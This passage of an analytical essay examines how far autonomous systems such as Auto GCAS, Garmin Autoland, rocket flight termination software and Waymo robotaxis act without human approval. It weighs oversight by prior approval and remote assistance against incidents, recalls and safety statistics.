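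This delay fits Mindell's claim that people hold back autonomy when lives are at stake, but here holding it back probably led to deaths. In 2001 an F-16 without Auto GCAS flew into the ground, killing the test pilot Aaron George and the photographer Judson Brohmer. The commander of George's old squadron said the system could have saved them.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both counts are partly a judgement, because nobody can be sure that a pilot would not have recovered in time without it.

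In December 2025 a Taiwanese pilot passed out in an F-16 without Auto GCAS, and the jet fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000. His wingman's repeated radio calls woke him, and he landed safely. If Auto GCAS had acted first, the incident would probably have counted as a save. But radio calls are a poor substitute for the system. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) links two fatal Taiwanese crashes, in 2020 and 2022, to pilots passing out. Taiwan expects to start fitting the system in late 2026. Israel will soon add it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

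### Landing an aircraft when the pilot can't

Garmin's Autoland can land a small aircraft and stop it on the runway. Anyone on board can start it by pressing a button, so a passenger can use it if the only pilot collapses. It can also start itself if the pilot stops responding, for instance after the aircraft has automatically descended because it lost cabin pressure.

The software then looks for a runway it can reach with the remaining fuel, taking account of the weather, wind, terrain and runway length. It transmits an emergency code and uses a synthetic voice to give controllers the destination and estimated landing time. Controllers can't redirect it, so they have to move other traffic out of its way. A pilot can cancel Autoland at any time by pressing the autopilot disconnect button.

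Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. Two pilots were flying a Beechcraft King Air from Aspen, Colorado, without passengers, when the cabin suddenly lost pressure as they climbed through 23,000 feet. They put on oxygen masks, and the aircraft's emergency descent mode came on by itself, according to Gate Checked's *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue* (2025). Autoland then activated automatically. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that both pilots were conscious and chose to monitor the system because the flying conditions were complex. They could have disconnected it and flown the aircraft themselves. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

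The aircraft's automated radio calls announced "pilot incapacitation", according to Particle.news' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*. The pilots were not incapacitated, but early news reports repeated the error, including AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*. The software could only infer the pilots' condition from how they used the controls. The error did little harm here, since controllers would have cleared the way anyway, but "no response from the pilot" would have been more accurate.

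Starting automatically is valuable because a person short of oxygen often feels fine. If the software started only when the pilot reported feeling unfit, the pilot might be unconscious before it started. In 2005 the crew of Helios Airways flight 522 lost consciousness after their aircraft failed to pressurise. The autopilot kept the aircraft flying until it ran out of fuel near Athens, and all 121 people on board died.

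The King Air landing fits Mindell's preference for adjustable automation well, because Autoland took over without asking the pilots but let them take back control. However, the pilots might have landed safely without it, and one successful landing provides little evidence about how often Autoland would fail.

### Destroying a rocket that goes off course

For decades, a range safety officer on the ground decided whether to destroy a rocket. The officer watched tracking data and a map showing where the debris would fall if the engines stopped at that moment. If that point crossed a boundary line, the officer sent a coded radio command that set off explosives meant to break open the rocket's tanks or casing and stop it from flying on towards people. In 1986 an officer destroyed the space shuttle Challenger's two boosters, which had kept flying after the shuttle broke apart.

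An autonomous flight termination system decides on board whether to destroy the rocket. Simpson's *Autonomous Flight Safety System* describes a NASA prototype with duplicate processors that received data from satellite positioning and motion sensors. Before launch, engineers load a file of limits for that flight. Typical rules concern whether the rocket has left its permitted corridor, whether it has passed a certain point on time, and how long it may continue without reliable position data. If the flight breaks a rule, the computer fires the explosives.

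The launch site's safety officials set the rules, and in the United States the FAA must also license most commercial launches. According to Tech Briefs, NASA's programmers based the types of rule on those that human officers had used. The software applies the rules without an officer who can use discretion during the flight.

Speed was part of the reason for the change. A rocket travelling at 2 kilometres per second covers 6 kilometres in the three seconds a person might need to notice a problem, decide and press a button. NASA's *Autonomous Flight Safety System* also lists cheaper launches and launching from sites without their own safety equipment as aims. The company that built the first commercial unit with NASA's help expected the work to take a year, but it took four years and hundreds of mandatory tests, according to Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*.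 Marzolf (2025) writes that SpaceX began relying on an autonomous system for its Falcon 9 rocket in 2017, and that such systems were standard equipment on space launches by 2025.

Human control also produced false alarms. In May 2017 safety officials lost tracking data from Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket and destroyed it about four minutes into its flight, although it was flying normally. A contractor had set up ground equipment incorrectly. Like the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado, the officials had followed their procedures and had little other information. An onboard system would not have needed the link to the ground to determine the rocket's position.

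Testing the rules is not enough, because other parts of the system can fail. On the first flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the rocket began to tumble and the onboard system correctly fired its explosives, but the rocket stayed in one piece for about 40 seconds. The charges were too weak to break it up quickly, and a range safety officer could have done no better with them. SpaceX had to strengthen the charges.

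On a crewed rocket, an unnecessary termination command could also endanger the astronauts. An escape system has to pull their capsule clear before the explosives go off. NASA has published separate guidance on certifying termination software for crewed flights.

### When a machine should not wait for an answer

These systems work without a person's approval partly because each has a narrow task. Auto GCAS only keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground, and a termination system only ends a rocket's flight. Engineers can describe the dangerous situations in advance, simulate thousands of them and check whether the system responds correctly. Mindell stresses people's ability to notice the unforeseen, but that ability matters less when the only question is whether an aircraft can still clear the ground.

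Time is short in all three cases, though to different degrees. The F-16 student had seconds, while the King Air's pilots had several minutes and could have made the decision themselves. The stronger reason to let Autoland start by itself is that there may be nobody able to respond.

Failing to act is also usually far worse than a false alarm. If a crash is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary pull-up, then considering only those two harms, Auto GCAS should take over whenever the chance of a crash is above about 1 in 10,000. But it would then interrupt pilots so often that they would switch it off and lose its protection, which the calculation leaves out. Waiting until the last safe moment largely avoids this problem, because by then an alert pilot would already have acted. A false alarm is worse for a rocket's owners, because it destroys the rocket, but people below could die if the system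 fails to act.

### Is prior approval a form of oversight?

People who count prior approval as human oversight can point out that people made the important decision in advance, under better conditions. The officials who set a rocket's limits have months to consult specialists and study simulations, while an officer at a console has seconds and may be tired or frightened. Those officials exercise more control than the Patriot crew did, which had little but the computer's classification to rely on.

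The arrangement can also look like the machine overseeing the person. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes collision-avoidance systems as supervisors that let pilots fly without interruption until safety is at risk. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls Auto GCAS arguably a successful case of teamwork between people and automation, and notes that it uses no machine learning. The people who approve its rules can inspect and understand them.

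Hobbs and colleagues suggest using the same arrangement with AI controllers too complex to verify fully. Engineers would thoroughly test a simple monitor and let it overrule the complex controller. People could then approve the limits of the AI's behaviour without having to predict everything it might do.

The main objection to treating prior approval as enough is that oversight should include the chance to notice when a rule does not fit the case. Starliner's crew and controllers had that chance when they set aside a flight rule and docked, but nobody has it when a machine applies a rule in half a second. If prior approval were enough, a landmine would also be under human oversight, because someone decided to bury it.

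Prior approval also depends on the approvers having good information. Boeing's MCAS software acted without the pilots' approval, had a narrow task and had passed certification, yet it contributed to both 737 MAX crashes. US investigators later found that Boeing had not properly informed the FAA's certification engineers of a change that made MCAS more powerful. Auto GCAS, by contrast, stays off when equipment it needs has failed, alerts the pilot when it starts and stops, and has an off switch.

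Both sides have a point, because they mean control over different things. Prior approval gives people control over the rule, but not over each use of it. That seems to be enough when the situation closely resembles those in which engineers tested the rule, and when people can find out how it performed and change it. Auto GCAS meets these conditions, as it has to record data about every recovery. Safety officials can likewise revise a rocket's limits before the next launch. The people who buried a landmine have no such opportunity, and it can still kill someone decades after the war ends.

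## Robotaxis and the people who answer their questions

A robotaxi is a taxi with no driver. When its software can't determine how to proceed, the car can send a question to a person in an office, possibly on another continent. The software that destroys a stray rocket works without such help, applying limits that people set before launch. A robotaxi can't rely on prior approval to the same extent, because nobody can write a rule for every misplaced cone and broken traffic light in a city.

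Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, grew out of the Google project that Mindell criticised in 2015. He expected then that fully driverless cars would not be the most successful kind. By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week with nobody in the driver's seat, according to Nusca (2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). That month California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

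### How a car gets help

Most of the companies insist they offer remote assistance, not remote driving. Aurora runs driverless lorries on American highways. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the company told the US senator Edward Markey that its staff can only make suggestions, and that a lorry that got no answer would do something safe, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's letter to Markey, sent the same day, describes a similar arrangement for its cars.

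Suppose a delivery van is blocking a Waymo's lane and the software can't determine with confidence whether to wait or go around. The car sends a request, and Waymo's system passes it to an available agent trained for that kind of problem. The agent looks at images from the car's cameras and answers the question or suggests a path. The car's software then checks the suggestion against its sensor data and can follow, delay or reject it. In one example from Waymo, a car waited for a cyclist to cross the suggested path before taking it.

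The exchange takes seconds on average, after which the agent can help another car. The software controls the steering and brakes throughout, so the agent never has to react in time to prevent a collision. Waymo says the software resolves the issue itself in most cases before an agent answers. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty. A more experienced team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions, police officers and towing.

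About 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars. About half of Waymo's agents worked in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in the Philippines.

Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 70 × 60 × 24 × 7 = 705,600 minutes a week. Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, so even agents who never paused would have had an average of less than 1.8 minutes for each ride. That is too little time for them to have been secretly driving the cars. But it is enough for three 30-second answers per ride, so the calculation does not show that the cars seldom needed help.

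The median one-way message delay was about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. A car at 30 miles per hour travels 2 metres in the shorter time and 3.4 metres in the longer. The difference would be serious for someone trying to steer, but it hardly affects someone telling a stationary car whether a traffic light is broken, because that person needs several seconds to look at the pictures and reply.

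Tesla, which opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, allows remote driving. In its letter, Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to arrive. An operator can take control only when the car is going no faster than 2 miles per hour, and can then drive it at up to 10. The limit is sensible because the car keeps moving while the link carries a picture to the operator and a command back. If that took half a second, a car at 10 miles per hour would travel about 2 metres, while one at 65 would travel more than 14.

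| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay | Where they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad (median) | United States and Philippines |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, drive at up to 10 mph | Not given | Texas and California |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | 333 ms at worst | United States |
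| May Mobility | Suggest manoeuvres, or approve ones the vehicle proposes | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Michigan |
| Aurora (lorries) | Give information and advice | Not given | Texas and Pennsylvania |

Waymo's closest equivalent to Tesla's remote driving is a tool for moving a car at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

### Are the helpers driving?

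Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, disputes the companies' distinction between advising a car and driving it. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that an agent who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. Waymo has said that such advice is only one more input to the car's software. Koopman replies that the accelerator pedal in a modern car is also just one input to a computer, yet nobody doubts that the person pressing it is driving.

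In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith looks instead at what the car does while it waits for advice. Waymo classes its cars as level 4 on a scale of 0 to 5 from SAE International, an engineering standards body. This scale is separate from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. A level 4 car handles all the driving within set areas or conditions, including bringing itself to a safe stop, and never needs a person to take over. Smith writes that a car qualifies as level 4 if it keeps moving safely or pulls over while it waits. A car that stops in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3, where the car still needs a person as a fallback.

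Smith's test is the more useful of the two, because anyone on the pavement can see whether a car has blocked the road. An agent who cannot brake, and who sees the road only when the car sends a request, is in a very different position from a driver, although Koopman is right that the agent's answer can determine what the car does next. He accepts that agents are not full remote operators, and says the real issue is whether the car and the agent are safe enough together.

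### What the companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox in February 2026. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven companies refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles. Waymo was the only one with agents overseas, and the only one where a large share of agents had no US driving licence. Average delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and there is no federal standard for acceptable delay. Every company said its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's staff doubted this.

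Waymo gave two reasons for withholding the frequency. It said that the raw number of requests was "not material to understanding the performance" of its system, and that the number was a trade secret that would give competitors deep insight into its engineering progress. These reasons are hard to reconcile, because if competitors could use the number to judge how well the technology works, regulators could too.

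Waymo has a point about raw counts, which would mix questions about litter with questions about school buses and include requests that the car then resolved itself. The companies could avoid this problem by reporting only how often a car could not continue without help. Without that number, nobody outside the companies can tell how much robotaxis depend on people.

Markey's objections to overseas staff are less convincing. His office argues that distance makes communication slower and therefore riskier, but Waymo's overseas link adds only a tenth of a second to an exchange lasting several seconds. The lack of a US licence is a more reasonable worry because traffic rules differ between countries. Waymo says it trains its overseas agents in local road rules, retrains all agents every six months and gives the most complex tasks only to staff in the United States. Error rates from each centre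 would be better evidence than the type of licence agents hold.

### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented mistake by a Waymo agent happened at an American centre. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was driving east along East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. A school bus on the other side of the road had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires traffic in both directions to stop for a bus in this situation.

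The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus on the bus's side of the road. The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for an answer, another car passed the bus on the Waymo's side. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The findings are preliminary, and the board has not yet determined the cause.

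Markey's office asked whether the agent lacked a US licence or had seen outdated images because of a slow connection. The agent's location makes the first explanation unlikely, and the NTSB did not mention a connection problem in its account. The agent may have misread the images or answered too quickly.

The mistake shows a gap in the companies' assurance about bad advice. When an agent suggests a path, the car can compare it with what its sensors detect and refuse to drive into a cyclist. But the Waymo sent its query about the bus because its software was uncertain about the signals, so it had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. The roles were reversed for the crew of the Patriot battery that shot down a British jet in 2003, who had to rely on a computer's classification. In both cases, the side that was supposed to check the other lacked independent information.

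ESA's cargo ship needed permission from several people to move closer to the space station, but any one of them could send it away. Waymo could similarly require a car stopped for a school bus to wait until two agents had separately told it to go. An unnecessary wait would hold up traffic for a few seconds, which is trivial compared with the risk of hitting a child.

Human error explains only part of Waymo's trouble with school buses. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes moved off before its signals were switched off. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, but had not anticipated that this could make them behave dangerously around school buses. As *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After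 School Bus Violations* explains, the software could determine that the car was obstructing the school bus and should drive on.

Waymo updated the software in November 2025 and filed a recall in December. A robotaxi recall usually means new software, not a garage visit. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the school bus violations it knew of had happened after it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026.

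### More questions than people to answer them

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights there went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, but sometimes a car sent a request to a human agent to confirm that it could go.

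Waymo (2026) later told California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, that a car in this position waits until an agent has dealt with its request. On the ten-level scale, the car was at level 5, action by consent, for this one decision. This worked well until about 5 p.m., when requests began arriving faster than agents could answer them. Cars stood at dark intersections and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

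A simple calculation shows how suddenly such a system can fail. If 70 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, together they can clear 140 requests a minute. The number of agents is Waymo's figure from two months later, and the other inputs are invented. When 130 requests arrive each minute, hardly any cars wait. When 200 arrive, the queue grows by 60 cars a minute. After ten minutes 600 cars are waiting, and a new request will take 600 ÷ 140, or more than four minutes, to reach an agent. The real agents also had other cities to look after.

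This may be why earlier, smaller power cuts had given Waymo little warning. The staff could cope with almost any load below their limit, but fell steadily behind once demand exceeded it. One agent for every 43 cars is plenty when the cars run into trouble independently, but a power cut, flood or earthquake makes many of them request help at once.

During the 11 hours from noon, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. Waymo pointed out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) stated that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it appears to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

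At least three Waymos obstructed emergency services, according to SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a March hearing that the city's emergency department had called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and that one staff member had spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie had to call a contact at the company himself.

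Experts disagreed about what had gone wrong. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having trouble. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wanted the federal government to regulate remote operations and require backup staff for emergencies, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). However, Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, said in CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* that the cars could have pulled over by themselves, and that less human involvement would have made them safer.

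Riggs is right about the dark intersections. Most of the cars probably had enough information to cross or park, but they obstructed traffic because they were required to wait for a person. Cummings's point still applies whenever a car does need an answer. More staff would raise the limit calculated above but not remove it, whereas cutting requests from 200 a minute to 100 would clear the queue without hiring anyone.

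Waymo mainly chose to have its cars ask fewer questions. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days, and now gave the cars information about power cuts so that they didn't have to ask as often before crossing intersections where the traffic lights were out. JPL had similarly relaxed its early limits on Perseverance's self-driving. Waymo also set up an alert for sudden surges in requests, so that staff could act sooner.

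None of this solved the wider problem of crowded streets. Waymos were involved in gridlock during San Francisco's Independence Day celebrations on 4 July 2026. Lurie then asked for statewide rules on robotaxis during emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026).

### Closed lanes and the freeway ban

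A robotaxi that requests help too often can block a street, but it may not request help at all if it makes a mistake without detecting any uncertainty. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and in spring 2026 several of its cars drove into freeway construction zones. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up among the construction signs and lights while police chased it, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

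Waymo stopped its freeway service in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software could fail to recognise a construction zone, or could enter one because it gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Remote assistance is little help with the first fault, because a car that has not recognised a construction zone is unlikely to send a question about it. Waymo's agents would probably miss the problem too, because they do not watch the cars between requests.

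Waymo resumed freeway rides in late July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction area on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The department called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that such incidents had continued despite the corrections made after May (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other such situations.

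Waymo also stopped carrying passengers on freeways in its other markets. It kept testing there with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to Kelety (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Rides on ordinary streets continued.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Its recall documents list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. The other recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had been obeying an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

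Waymo had finished the software update for hand signals on 6 November, before it filed the recall. It had no final remedy for the closed lanes by the end of the month and had stopped its cars from using freeways in the meantime, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Aurora, by contrast, plans to add 200 driverless lorries by the end of 2026 and to have 30,000 on American highways by 2030, according to *California to Waymo* (Land Line, 2026).

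### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

Waymo reports that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers would have had, 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death, and 93 per cent fewer in which pedestrians were injured. The company made these comparisons itself and has an obvious interest in them, but it has to report its crashes to NHTSA, so others can check much of the evidence. Independent analyses by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that its cars are safer, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

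Some of the figures used against Waymo are weak evidence. Land Line reports that its cars were involved in 536 of the 572 crashes of autonomous vehicles in California in the first ten and a half months of 2026. That share mostly reflects how many of the state's autonomous vehicles belong to Waymo, and the count doesn't account for miles driven or fault. In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymos tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) found in federal data that the company's crash rate per million miles was falling.

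Better objections concern what the comparison leaves out. An overall average can hide a particular weakness. Waymo has offered freeway rides for only part of the period, so its good record, built mainly on city streets, is weak evidence of how its cars behave at 65 miles per hour near road workers. The crash figures also omit the incidents with closed lanes, none of which ended in a crash, as well as the delayed ambulance and the illegal passes of school buses. Human drivers in Austin did no better, since they drove five of the six vehicles that passed the bus.

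Deaths are too rare for firm conclusions. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so average driving would lead to roughly three deaths over 270 million miles. City driving differs from the national average, and with numbers this small, chance could easily hide or exaggerate a real difference. The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are far more common.

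The figures also measure the combined performance of the cars, the remote agents and the people who decide where the service may run, so they cannot show how safe the cars would be without agents to answer their questions. Even so, there is now good evidence that Waymo's service causes fewer injuries on city streets than human drivers would, and the DMV's decision to ban the cars only from freeways is consistent with that evidence.

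A good average safety record may not protect a company from the consequences of a single terrible crash. In October 2023 another driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it. Pulling over is normally safe, but the software had not detected her there. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi business. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Nusca that people expect automated vehicles to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers.

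### What became of the 2015 prediction

Mindell's prediction has failed for robotaxis. The leading American service has nobody in the driver's seat, and it operates in crowded cities rather than the campuses and retirement communities where he expected such cars to appear. Whether driverless cars are "the most successful" depends on how success is measured, since private cars that assist a driver still vastly outnumber them. But he doubted that driverless cars would be safe enough for general use and challenged others to show him a fully autonomous car that was safer, which the injury figures now do.

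His main reason was that a driverless car would need to identify objects perfectly, carry perfect maps and avoid all software glitches. Waymo has had plenty of glitches, but its record is good because human drivers also make many mistakes, and because Waymo can fix a fault in all its cars after finding it in one. The school-bus and construction-zone recalls show that these fixes do not always work the first time.

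Mindell was more perceptive about the car's design and its owner. Google abandoned its small prototype without a steering wheel in 2017, and Waymo built its service on ordinary car models that still have one. Passengers can press a button to make the car pull over, much like the red stop button he thought every car would need. But Zoox now carries passengers in vehicles without a steering wheel. Mindell also doubted that people would let a big, opaque corporation do the driving. People now take hundreds of thousands of rides a week, which suggests that many don't mind, but he was right about the opacity, since Waymo refuses to say how often its cars need help.

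Robotaxis support Mindell's claim that every useful robot depends on people, and let us state it more exactly. Waymo had one remote agent for every 43 cars, as well as mechanics, cleaners and recovery crews to keep the fleet running. If agents don't answer, a car may pull over or block an intersection. Only the companies know how far a typical car can drive before it needs an answer. But people do a much smaller share of the work than they did for Predator, which needed about 40 people on duty to keep one aircraft over its area.

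Robotaxis fit less well with Mindell's claim that people reduce a robot's autonomy when it leaves the laboratory. For years Waymo tested its cars with a person behind the wheel who could take over, and then removed that person to carry the public. This is the reverse of what Mindell described, in a setting where lives are at stake. The early confirmation checks and the freeway ban do fit his account, since Waymo and the DMV limited what the cars could do on their own. But Waymo relaxed its checks after the blackout, and it is trying to get the ban lifted. One exception is compatible with his weaker claim that people tend to add approvals, but it contradicts his stronger claim that human judgment tempers autonomy in every case, unless answering a car's occasional question counts as tempering it.

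Robotaxis count most against Mindell's preference for systems that a person can direct while they work. Waymo's agents can advise a car when it requests help, but they cannot take over the driving, and the service still has fewer injury crashes than human drivers would. Constant supervision is also dangerous when the supervisor stops paying attention. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel and could have braked at any moment, but investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone. Waymo avoids this problem because nobody has to keep watching a car that seldom needs help.

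The case against Mindell is still incomplete because Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, not with the same cars under close supervision. On freeways, an attentive person behind the wheel would probably have noticed the cones and steered away from the closed lanes. Waymo's current freeway tests could provide that comparison if the company published how often its specialists had to take over and how often they did so too late.
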